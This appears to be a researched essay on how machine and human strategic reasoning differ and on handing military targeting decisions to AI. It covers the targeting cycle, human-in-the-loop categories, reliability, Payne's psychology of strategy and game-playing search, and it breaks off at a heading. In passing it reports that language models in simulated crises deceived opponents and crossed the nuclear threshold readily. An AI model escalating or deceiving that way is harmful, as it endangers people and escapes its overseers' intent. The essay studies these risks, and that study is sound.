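# How machine and human strategic reasoning differ, and the delegation of tactical decisions to AI

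## Strategy, tactics and what it means to hand a decision to a machine

In military use, delegation means giving a machine a decision that a soldier or officer would otherwise make, within limits that people set in advance. Armed forces have done this for decades with a few kinds of weapon, most of them defensive, and they now do it, or plan to, in much more of the work of fighting. Software picks vehicles out of drone video, ranks possible targets, proposes which aircraft should attack which target, and in some weapons steers the last part of the flight after the pilot has lost contact. There are a great many of these decisions, and most are small. Whether a machine can make them safely depends partly on how it chooses against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, which differs from how people choose.

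### Strategy, operations and tactics

Military writers sort decisions into three levels: strategy, operations and tactics. Suppose a country's neighbour has occupied one of its ports, and the government wants the port back without a general war. Strategy is about how to use force, or other means such as sanctions and diplomacy, to achieve that political goal. The government might try to make the occupation so burdensome that the neighbour prefers to negotiate, but leave the neighbour's territory alone because an attack there could bring in a powerful ally. Operations arrange many fights over weeks so that together they serve the strategy. The general might decide to cut the coast road that supplies the garrison, and to destroy the air defences along it before sending aircraft to attack its bridges. Tactics are choices about how to fight a particular engagement, such as when two pilots decide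 from which direction, at what height and with which weapon to attack a mobile missile launcher near the road.

The operational level is a fairly recent addition. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, a paper for the US Marine Corps staff college, traces it to the US Army's 1982 field manual, which introduced it to connect tactical actions with military objectives. LeFever argues that the model fails now that officers also use it to explain how tactics bear on national policy. Strategic, operational and tactical are still the common terms, but the boundaries between them are loose. The attack on the launcher is no longer only a tactical matter if the missile also kills the ally's military advisers standing beside it.

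At every level there is an opponent who responds. The launcher's crew can switch off its radar, drive under trees or set out decoys. The garrison's commander can give up on the road and bring supplies in by sea at night. The neighbour's government can offer talks, annex the port, or call on its ally after all. Each side takes into account what it expects the other to do, and each move can spoil a plan that looked good the day before. Strategic reasoning is choosing an action by considering what other agents will do, and in this sense the pilots reason strategically as much as the government does. Software that plans the attack on the launcher works on a problem that changes as the crew responds, whereas the problem of planning routes for delivery vans stays mostly the same.

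### The targeting cycle

Many of the tactical decisions that armed forces are handing over to machines are part of the targeting cycle, the procedure for finding a possible target, deciding whether to attack it and checking the result. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual on joint targeting, divides the process for targets that turn up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" step combines several decisions, so the cycle is easier to follow as seven steps: detect, identify, nominate, match a weapon, approve, strike and assess.

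Detection begins when a drone's camera or a radar-warning receiver picks up something near the coast road. If a machine has this job, software scans the video and flags objects for people to look at. Missing an object is worse than raising a false alarm, because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm, but an object the software never flags drops out of the process without anyone knowing.

To identify the object, the staff turn more sensors on it until they know what it is and exactly where it is. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed, since a launcher can drive away. Software that takes over this step labels the object, for example as a "launcher" or "fuel truck", and every later step depends on that label. Monocle's 2026 article *Balancing ethics and efficiency* lists automatic vehicle recognition as one of four kinds of AI that armed forces use today, along with guidance that takes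 a drone to its target after the radio link fails, navigation without GPS, and software that plans routes and coordinates several units. From this point on, a person or a machine must also keep track of the launcher. If the track is lost, the staff have to locate the launcher again, and may have to restart the search from scratch.

Nomination puts the launcher forward as a candidate and ranks it against the others. A machine that nominates in effect decides which candidates a commander sees. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, calls this a "triage trap", in which the commander still chooses, but from a list that software has already sorted.

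Matching a weapon to a target is the step closest to plain calculation. Specialists enter the target's size, shape and hardness, the height and range of release, and the weapon's angle of fall, and a model returns the expected damage or the number of weapons needed. They also estimate the harm to civilians. A machine can do this for hundreds of pairings of aircraft and targets in the time a person takes to do a few. But the Department of Defense manual warns that each estimate applies only to particular conditions, and that fairly minor variations can make it inaccurate.

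Approval is a different sort of decision. An officer with the authority checks the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance before approving or rejecting the strike. Where civilians may die, US doctrine forbids deciding by a numerical procedure alone. Under British doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The article gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths, whom intelligence has positively identified and whom a strike could lawfully kill. The commander is also in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and the strike would almost certainly end the talks. To delegate approval, people would have to write the judgment about whether a lawful strike should go ahead into the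 machine's limits beforehand, or leave it out.

In the strike itself, the order goes to a crew or a weapon, and checks on the target's identity continue up to the moment of attack. A homing missile already steers itself. Further delegation would let the weapon continue or break off the attack based on its own sensors. The next step is to assess whether the weapon hit, whether the launcher still works and whether to attack again. A machine's assessment directly affects the next round, so if it wrongly counts the launcher as destroyed, the bombers fly down the coast road into the launcher's range.

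The US manual notes that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out these steps on its own, from finding a target to striking it and making the first assessment, with much less coordination and approval. A drone with suitable software can do the same with no crew aboard.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

A decision-support system recommends an action, and a person accepts or rejects it. It can serve any step of the cycle. For the launcher, it might display a recommended target, aircraft and bomb. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition is close to the wording of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive also describes an intermediate category, semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or "specific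 target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not.

The boundary is hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt them one by one, because the operator selected a formation that no longer exists. The definition fails here because the enemy responded to danger in an ordinary way.

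The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to decision-support software that just nominates targets, however strongly the nominations shape what a commander does.

The more familiar terms describe the person's role. A human *in* the loop must approve each action. A human *on* the loop can only stop the machine, which otherwise proceeds. A human *out* of the loop activates an autonomous weapon and then neither approves its actions nor can call it back. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the American semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to what the directive calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

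These labels describe how a weapon is used, so a change of orders is enough to move the same machine from one category to another. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call when the drone finds a possible target, which puts the person in the loop. American targeting doctrine may be moving toward keeping people on the loop. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, a revision that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish anticipates a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and people monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human always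 remains in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Militaries delegated the whole sequence, including the strike, to machines before any of this. Automated air defences exist because a missile or a salvo of rockets may leave a crew too little time to approve each shot. People set the conditions beforehand, such as a sector of sky, a range of speeds and a period of hours, and the system fires at whatever meets them. War on the Rocks calls these defences the closest precedent for AI in targeting, since they complete engagements without human intervention, though only under narrow conditions. The American directive exempts such supervised systems from its special senior review when they protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition already allowed supervised autonomous systems to defend crewed bases and platforms,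 but not to target people.

Armed forces have also delegated targeting decisions in attack. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars without an operator choosing among them. ICRC (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that the limits on where these weapons may operate and what they may attack are loosening.

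So the novelty is how much judgment the preset limits have to replace. Writing limits for an object flying at a warship at great speed is fairly easy, but writing them for a truck beside a village is harder, because whether to attack it depends on what it carries, who is nearby, and what is happening in the negotiations that week.

### Reliability and predictability

Before handing a decision to a machine, a commander wants to know how reliable and how predictable it is, two properties that people often confuse. Reliability is how often a system does what its task requires across the conditions it meets. Predictability is how well a particular observer can forecast what the system will do. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes predictability simply as the idea that AI should do what people expect it to do.

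The owner of the port in the earlier example might retake it and install an air-defence battery with a choice of two control programs. Program A is predictable but unreliable, because in trials against 100 missiles it always shoots down the 60 that come in from the sea and ignores the 40 that come in over land. Program B is reliable, shooting down 97 of the 100, but it is unpredictable. The three missiles that get through and the order in which the battery fires change from trial to trial, with no pattern that the crew can find.

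The crew can make up for A's weakness by putting guns on the landward side. B will miss few missiles, but the crew cannot say when it is safe to send a friendly helicopter across the battery's field of fire. Predictability also depends on who is observing. A's 60 per cent success rate holds only until the enemy learns how A behaves and sends every missile over land, after which the rate will fall to zero.

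Researchers have begun to put numbers on this sort of difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate cannot separate a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. One of their remedies is a consistency score. They run each task several times, take the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}$, and compute

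$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2,$$

which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails on that task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average over tasks. Program A scores a perfect 1, because every missile is either a certain hit or a certain miss. Program B, if each missile has a 97 per cent chance of being hit, scores about 0.88. The worse air defence gets the better mark, which is as it should be for a measure of repeatability.

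Different communities use the word "predictability" differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one component of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, and define it as how well the confidence a system reports matches how often it is right. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, adopts the same scheme. Diplomats and arms-control specialists use the word more broadly. Panellists at a UN webinar, summarised in Richard's *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (2026), described predictability as the ability to anticipate how a weapon will function across the full range of circumstances its users expect. One panellist feared that policymakers would confuse this with accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on a test set. A battery's score of 97 per cent on the test range does not show how it will behave when the enemy tries something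 new.

### Two kinds of AI and four questions

The argument about machines and strategic reasoning is mostly about two kinds of AI. Some systems learn by self-play, which means playing a game against copies of themselves an enormous number of times and keeping what wins. The strongest programs for chess and the board game Go learned this way, but the method requires a game with rules and a score. Language models learn to predict text, and their makers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. They don't need a game, and will offer a plan for retaking the port to anyone who describes the situation. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the American Maven system, which runs Anthropic's language model Claude, helped to generate and rank targets.

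Four questions decide how much of the work on the launcher, from the first blur on a screen to the damage report, a commander could sensibly hand to either:

- How do people, self-play systems and language models each choose an action against an opponent, and where do they really differ?
- What do those differences do to reliability and predictability, above all when the enemy is looking for the machine's weak points?
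- Can a force delegate tactical decisions and keep strategy in human hands, or do tactical choices carry strategic ones along with them?
- How have such systems performed in trials and in war, how well do people supervise them, and what rules and organisation follow from that record?

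## How people reach strategic decisions, and the claim that machines do it differently

People judge an enemy with minds that evolved for living among other people, and psychologists and historians have described how this affects decisions about war. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist and professor of strategy at King's College London, argued in 2018 that machines lack this background and will therefore make decisions about war differently from people. He has since changed his mind about much of this. Assessing either his earlier or his later view requires knowing how people make these decisions.

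### Reading other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what someone else believes, wants and intends, including their false beliefs. The general who wants to cut the coast road needs it both to guess what the garrison's commander expects and to plant a false expectation by bombing somewhere else first. In *Will machines make strategy?* (Engelsberg Ideas), Payne describes human mind-reading as a mixture of instinctive empathy and conscious reflection. It is good enough for most purposes, but stress, anger or a sharpened sense of "us" and "them" easily impairs it.

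The habit is so strong that people use it where it does them no good. In a talk at Oxford, Payne described a 2014 experiment in which chimpanzees beat people at a guessing game. Two players sit back to back and each picks one of two shapes. One wins if the shapes match, the other if they differ. To see what perfect play looks like, suppose the mismatcher must hand over three sweets when both choose circles, one when both choose squares, and none otherwise. If the mismatcher picks circles with probability $q$, the matcher can expect $3q$ sweets from choosing circles and $1-q$ from choosing squares. The mismatcher loses least when these are equal:

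$$3q = 1-q, \qquad q = \tfrac14.$$

So the mismatcher should pick circles a quarter of the time, at random. The chimpanzees came very close to the mathematical solution of their game and adjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the rewards. People did much worse. Payne thinks they were trying to second-guess each other, while the chimpanzees just responded to the sweets they won. That is plausible, but people and chimpanzees differ in many other ways, and the game does not show that second-guessing caused the difference.

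Why people have this ability to such a degree is less certain. Payne's explanation starts from fighting. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar linked the size of a primate's neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to the size of the group it lives in, and by extending the trend he estimated a natural human group of about 150. Payne argues that war pushed our ancestors into larger groups, and he borrows the reason from Frederick Lanchester, who published mathematical laws of combat in 1916. If everyone on one side can attack everyone on the other, each side loses fighters in proportion to the size of its enemy, and between equally good fighters the quantity $A^2-B^2$ stays constant. Fifty fighters who meet thirty therefore win with

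$$\sqrt{50^2-30^2}=40$$

survivors. In a series of one-to-one duels they would have had twenty. A band that could hold together people who were not close relatives had a large advantage, and holding them together took constant judgement about whom to trust.

In *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*, a review of two of Payne's books in The Strategy Bridge, T. Greer finds this hard to reconcile with the evidence. Archaeologists have found much less evidence of war in the Pleistocene, when humans evolved, than in the Mesolithic that followed. Between about 10 and 15 per cent of foraging societies had no experience of war when anthropologists first met them. Greer also points out that each fighter does best by hanging back while others take the risks. Payne answers that violence eliminated groups full of shirkers, and he cites a hunter-gatherer community in 1840s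 California with 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people, against 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000 worldwide in 2007. One community from the 1840s is weak evidence about the Pleistocene, and in the Engelsberg essay Payne treats hunting large animals and sharing childcare as equally plausible origins. Little of what follows depends on which explanation is right, since people infer what others are thinking however they became good at it.

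### Emotion, esteem and overconfidence

Anger makes people more certain of their beliefs and decisions, and Greer calls the evidence for this strong. An angry minister and a sad one can therefore make quite different plans from the same intelligence report. Anger also weakens empathy, so an angry leader may feel more certain about the enemy while understanding them less well.

Concern for esteem can be the reason for fighting. In a memo during the Vietnam War, an official in Lyndon Johnson's administration attributed 70 per cent of the motive for escalation to avoiding humiliation, and the other 30 per cent to both keeping Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping the South Vietnamese to live more freely. The percentages are one insider's impression, but Payne found scores of similar decisions by Johnson, Richard Nixon and their officials. People tend to treat an insult to their group as an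 insult to themselves, which is why a president can take a national setback personally.

People are also overconfident, overestimating their chance of success in risky ventures and their control over events. And they are loss averse, so they will suffer more to keep something than to gain it. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* (1832) is still the central text of strategic studies, claimed that defence is stronger than attack. Payne uses loss aversion to explain this claim, arguing that soldiers fight harder for ground they already hold.

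It is unclear how far these laboratory findings apply to cabinets and headquarters, and Payne concedes that it is difficult to establish how psychology shapes strategy. Greer adds that some of the habits may be less universal than they look. Cross-cultural psychologists have found that optimism bias takes different forms in East Asian and Western populations, so a psychology of strategy based on Western subjects and wars may partly describe habits specific to Western strategists.

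### Misreading the opponent

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, applied this kind of psychology to relations between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) credits him with showing that biases systematically distort how leaders interpret an adversary's intentions, often causing hostility to escalate from harmless beginnings.

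Suppose the neighbour that occupied the port moves air-defence batteries up the coast because it fears an air raid. The owner's general thinks the neighbour is preparing a further advance and brings bombers forward. The neighbour takes the bombers as proof that the raid was coming all along. Each government knows that its own move was defensive and assumes that the other side knows it too. The common error of explaining one's own actions by circumstances and other people's by character makes this worse, because each government thinks it was forced to act and the other side is aggressive.

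Jervis worked mainly from historical cases. Before the First World War, for instance, leaders underestimated their opponents' resolve and overestimated their own powers of persuasion. But hindsight makes misperception easy to find, and suspicion is sometimes correct. Jervis also recognised that too little suspicion can be a mistake, as when a government treats a determined aggressor as merely frightened and encourages it with concessions. His work gives strategists a reason to doubt a confident judgement that an enemy is either aggressive or merely frightened.

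### Friction and the experienced commander

Even a commander who reads the enemy correctly must contend with what Clausewitz called friction, the accumulation of small accidents, delays and errors that makes real war differ from war on paper. A bomber turns back with engine trouble, a message arrives late, or cloud covers a road and the launcher on it moves before anyone looks again. Clausewitz thought the great commander's gift was to decide well despite imperfect information and danger. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne described this gift as something close to instinct and noted that Clausewitz lacked the science to explain it.

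Gary Klein, an American psychologist, later supplied much of the explanation. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions, expecting to hear how they had compared their options. Mostly the commanders had not compared any. Klein called their method recognition-primed decision-making. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which signs to watch, what is likely to happen next, and the usual course of action. The commander then imagines carrying out that action and, if it seems to work, orders it. If it doesn't, the commander adjusts it or tries the next one. This process quickly finds the first workable option rather than the best of several.

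One of Klein's cases shows how much this can accomplish. A lieutenant's crew was hosing a fire in the kitchen of a small house, but the water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should have made it. The lieutenant recognized from experience that the pattern was wrong, but he did not know why. He ordered everyone out, and shortly afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement that he did not know existed.

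This evidence comes largely from interviews after the event, and people often remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. Such recognition also works only under certain conditions. In a 2009 joint paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on bias, agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback. Fire commanders come close to meeting these conditions, and air-defence crews and pilots who train constantly may too. A head of government may face only one great crisis in a career and so lack that practice.

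Even so, leaders look for familiar patterns, and different patterns can lead to opposite advice. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy advised his brother, the president, against a surprise attack because it would be another Pearl Harbor. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, urged one because anything less would be another Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia.

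### Payne's argument

Payne set out his case in *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, a 2018 book, and that year in the journal *Survival*. Condensed from both, it has five steps:

1. Strategy is the purposeful use of violence for political ends, and people carry it out with minds that evolved for cooperating and fighting in groups.
2. Earlier technology left those minds in charge. Even with nuclear weapons, people still judged resolve, credibility and risk.
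3. AI makes decisions itself, and it lacks that history. It has no body, no survival instinct, no standing in a group to protect, and no emotions unless someone programs an imitation.
4. It therefore chooses differently. It pursues the objective that people give it as far as it can, where people settle for "good enough", and it does so without pride, fear, fatigue or loss aversion.
5. Its decisions about war will therefore be unlike ours, and sometimes unlike what its owners wanted.

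Payne (2018), in the *Survival* article *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore expected AI to favour the attacker, partly because of its speed and partly because a machine would not share the human reluctance to give ground, which helps the defender. He also expected problems with objectives, because people often discover what they want, and how badly they want it, only once fighting has started. Suppose ministers order a planning system to retake the port with the fewest possible losses. A few days later the neighbour parades captured sailors on television, and the same ministers now want the garrison crushed. Payne asks whether the machine should act on what people wanted at the outset, what they want now, or what it calculates they will want later. Each option could produce different targets.

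Payne's claim that machines make strategic decisions differently from people is more limited than its reputation suggests. According to Aaron Cross's review of Payne's book *Strategy, Evolution, and War* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Payne expected tactical AI to follow human strategic logic, only faster and without our biases. He expected the truly alien decisions to come from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine able to reason flexibly across any task. In another review, Shaffer (2019) calls the book "highly speculative", as Payne himself admits.

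### Does a different origin mean different behaviour?

The psychology in the first step is the best supported part of the argument, even if one doubts the story about prehistoric war. The second step is too simple because, as the previous section described, air defences and anti-radar drones were choosing when to fire long before modern AI. Machines had therefore already taken over some decisions to use force, though very narrow ones. But nuclear crises do support the larger point. Some American theorists of the 1950s and 1960s wanted to base nuclear strategy on game theory, the mathematics of choice among opponents, but the people making the decisions in the Cuban missile crisis did not work that way.

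The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. A machine's different history is not enough to predict its behaviour, because the problem it faces also shapes its choices. Lanchester's arithmetic of numerical advantage applies to anything that fights. Chimpanzees raiding their neighbours typically attack at odds of about ten to one and withdraw silently when they lack the numbers, and human raiders have long preferred ambush to pitched battle. A program that learned to win battles would presumably also learn to concentrate force, even without an evolutionary past.

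The guessing game also counts against inferring a decision-maker's behaviour from its origins. Chimpanzees live in groups, fight wars and share our ancestry up to about six million years ago, yet their play came closer to the mathematical solution than people's did. A decision-maker's goals and what it attends to seem to matter more than where it came from.

A machine's origin could still matter indirectly, because the machine may lack motives that people never think to write down. A government that asks for the port back assumes that everyone involved also wants to survive, keep its allies and be able to face the voters afterwards. Payne's worry about objectives holds up well on this reading, since it requires only that a machine do what it was told, even if it doesn't think in an alien way.

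### Human habits in machines trained on human writing

In 2018 Payne wrote that AI "is not susceptible" to loss aversion and the related habit of gambling more when losing. He later tested this on language models. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, gave five of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a series of stories with three options each: a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, or a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. All three are worth 0.5 points on average, so anyone who cares only about the average should be indifferent. He told each story once as a chance to gain and once as a threat of loss, and repeated each version 25 times per model. The share of choices that went to the safe option shows how much the wording mattered:

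| Story | Safe option when facing a loss | Safe option when facing a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Maritime crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

In the sporting story and the two military confrontations, the models took more risk when losing, as people do. In the trade and merger stories the wording made little difference, and in the career story the pattern reversed. When Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models the same choices in mathematical notation, both judged the options equal every time. He concludes that a model trained on human writing picks up from that writing the attitude to risk that goes with a particular kind of situation.

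The championship result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the version about gains, the game is tied with two minutes left and a certain half-point would win the title, so even an unbiased reasoner would choose it. The military stories are a fairer test, and the effect there is smaller. Payne did not give people the same stories, so the comparison with humans relies on earlier experiments.

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared successive OpenAI models with human players in a gambling task. Newer models took more risks and became more human-like in how they approached rewards and avoided penalties. But their loss aversion fell so low that they gave losses less weight than gains of the same size, and their choices were more deterministic than people's. These results may be compatible with those of the earlier comparison,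 since a gambling task has less of a story to trigger a human habit. Either way, a headquarters that buys a planning tool cannot assume that the tool has human biases or that it lacks them, and the next version may differ.

A model can pick up the habits in human writing without the motives that produced them. For example, it can write like a humiliated minister even though it has nothing to lose from humiliation. Payne suggests that an absence of fear may be one reason language models crossed the nuclear threshold so readily in the crises he simulated in 2026. He also points to the Cold War literature in their training data, much of which treats small nuclear weapons as usable.

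### Whether people are a good standard

All of this treats human judgement as the standard, but human judgement does not reliably produce good outcomes. Nikita Khrushchev failed to foresee how the United States would react to Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 1983 the NATO exercise Able Archer unintentionally alarmed the Soviet leadership. Payne wrote in 2018 that AI advisers could escape groupthink, excessive optimism and poor judgement of risk. If the 70 per cent in the Vietnam memo was anywhere near right, an adviser with no pride might have helped Johnson.

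But he also thought that emotion had sometimes protected people from being too clever. The records of Kennedy's meetings in 1962 show frightened, confused men trying to work out what to do, and he doubted that coolly calculating who could out-escalate whom would have served them better. It is difficult to know how much credit fear deserves, because people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and, as Payne points out, the only crises we can study are ones that ended without nuclear use. The outcome could owe as much to luck as to human wisdom.

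Judging a decision by its outcome requires someone to say which outcomes are good. If Johnson's government wanted above all to avoid humiliation, a machine that ignored humiliation would have given advice suited to a different goal. There is no reason to limit a machine to human accuracy in judging the enemy, or to human speed in matching bombs to targets, if it can do better. But human wishes are the only standard for what a war should achieve, however badly people pursue them.

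### How Payne changed his view

As late as 2021, Payne argued in *Minds Make Strategy* that AI "makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors", which he considered central to human strategy. He thought AI could therefore predict events in a bounded world such as poker but was less able to gauge intentions in strategy. The same year, he told the Carnegie Council that people would stay involved at the strategic level for the rest of his lifetime because of questions such as what an enemy intends or how hard it will fight.

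Payne took a very different view in his Engelsberg essay, published by late 2024. He argued that language is itself a model of the world and of other people's minds, so machines that master it have acquired "a window into human minds". He cited tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, recognised that other people can hold mistaken beliefs. He had also asked a language model whose training data ended in mid-2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine. It rated an invasion as likely in nine attempts out of ten, and its reasons included Vladimir Putin's sensitivity to slights. This test is weak, because Payne already knew the answer when he chose the question, and one correct forecast may be luck. His 2026 crisis simulation is better evidence, because the models in it reasoned about what their opponents believed, forecast their moves and deceived them.

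So the views that machines do not reason about other minds and that they are free of human bias have both been dropped. Payne still holds that machines don't feel anything and are not conscious. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, suggests that machine strategists would differ most in tempo, exchanging dozens of moves a day and constantly probing for advantage. He bases this on a small number of scenarios in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves, and he calls the evidence anecdotal.

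Much of the change in Payne's view reflects a change in the machines. His examples in 2018 were programs that played Go and poker and flew simulated dogfights, and he has taken back very little of what he said about them. In the Engelsberg essay he recalls Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, glancing across the board in anguish as he lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. The man sitting opposite was only there to place the stones for AlphaGo, which had no model of what Lee was thinking.

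## How game-playing systems choose their moves

AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee, chose its moves with two neural networks and a search. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings a training program adjusts until its outputs become useful. AlphaGo's policy network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look more promising. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from that position. The search uses both networks to explore possible continuations before AlphaGo chooses a move. For games with hidden pieces, some newer programs add a belief network, which estimates what those pieces are.

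### Learning by self-play

The networks get most of their skill from self-play. A system that starts from nothing begins by making random moves against a copy of itself. After each batch of games, the training program raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of moves that turned out worse. It also adjusts the value network to better match the actual results. The improved networks then play the next batch. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), attributes the method's speed to its built-in curriculum, in which the opponent is always about as good as the learner.

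DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaGo, first trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through self-play. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, used no human games, yet it became stronger than AlphaGo at Go and also excelled at chess and the Japanese game shogi. A move chosen after searching is usually better than the policy network's immediate suggestion, so AlphaZero's training program adjusted the network to favour the moves chosen by search. The next search then began from better suggestions.

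### Search and the PUCT rule

A Go position can have 250 legal moves, each with about as many replies, so no computer can examine every possible sequence of moves. AlphaGo and AlphaZero both used Monte Carlo tree search (*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In this method, the program runs thousands of simulations from the current position. In each one it picks a move, then a reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. The value network estimates the chance of winning from there, and the program includes that estimate in the running average for every move on the path.

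A rule called PUCT (predictor upper confidence bounds applied to trees) picks the move to follow at each step of a simulation. In position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the estimates that the search has collected so far after playing $a$.
- $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy network gave $a$ before the search began.
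- $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have already tried $a$, and the sum under the root counts the simulations that have tried any move $b$ from this position.
- $c$ is a constant that the programmers set. A larger $c$ makes the search spread its simulations more widely.

Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has seldom tried. Suppose that $c=1$ and that the search has run 100 simulations over three moves:

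| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.60 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Side | 0.30 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Centre | 0.10 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Corner has the best average, but the search has already tried it many times, so the next simulation tries Side. If three more tries leave Side's average at 0.50, its total falls to 0.652. Centre's total has meanwhile risen to 0.653, so Centre gets the next simulation. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most simulations, because a high average from four tries may be luck.

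### Move 37

The best-known move produced by this method is AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee, in 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals thought it wasted effort, and some commentators took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. CHIP's *Padł ostatni bastion. AI pokonało ludzkość w grze Stratego* (2026) gives the probability of the move as one in 10,000, which was the program's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose it.

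PUCT shows how a program could find a move that it rates as so unlikely. With $c=1$ and $P=0.0001$, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations, but 0.1 after a million. A small search would almost never try such a move, but a large one eventually does, particularly if the ordinary moves have scored poorly. After that, the value network's estimates matter more than how people usually play.

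AlphaGo won the match 4–1, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports. Lee won only the fourth game, after he played an unexpected move and AlphaGo replied badly. People have since found Go positions that defeat far stronger programs but would not trouble a relative newcomer, as Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes.

### Why hidden information calls for randomness

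In Go both players see the whole board, so it makes sense to look for the single best move. In war each side hides information and often acts without knowing what the other is doing at that moment. How good a choice is then depends on how often a player makes it, because an opponent can learn the pattern.

Suppose the port's owner can raid one of two supply depots, North or South. Destroying North is worth 2 and destroying South is worth 1. The neighbour has one air-defence battery and can guard only one depot, and a raid on a guarded depot earns nothing. The attacker's gains are:

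| | Battery at North | Battery at South |
|---|---|---|
| Raid North | 0 | 2 |
| Raid South | 1 | 0 |

Let the attacker go North with probability $p$. If the battery is at North, the attacker earns something only by going South, and expects $1-p$. If the battery is at South, the attacker expects $2p$. The defender will choose whichever is lower, so the attacker does best by making them equal:

$$1-p = 2p, \qquad p=\tfrac13.$$

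The same reasoning gives the defender's best choice. If the battery is at North with probability $d$, a raid on North is worth $2(1-d)$ and a raid on South is worth $d$. The two raids are worth the same amount, $\tfrac23$, when $d=\tfrac23$. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The attacker therefore raids North, the more valuable depot, only a third of the time. An attacker who goes there 60 per cent of the time because it is worth more still expects $\tfrac23$ at first, since the defender guards North two times in three. Once the defender notices the pattern in the record of raids and always guards North, the attacker gains only from the 40 per cent of raids that go South, and the expected payoff falls to 0.4.

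The example also shows why ordinary self-play has trouble with hidden information. If the attacker always raids North, the defender learns to guard North. The attacker then switches to South, the defender follows, and the attacker goes back to North. Each side keeps adapting to the other's last strategy, and neither settles on the right mixture.

### Ataraxos

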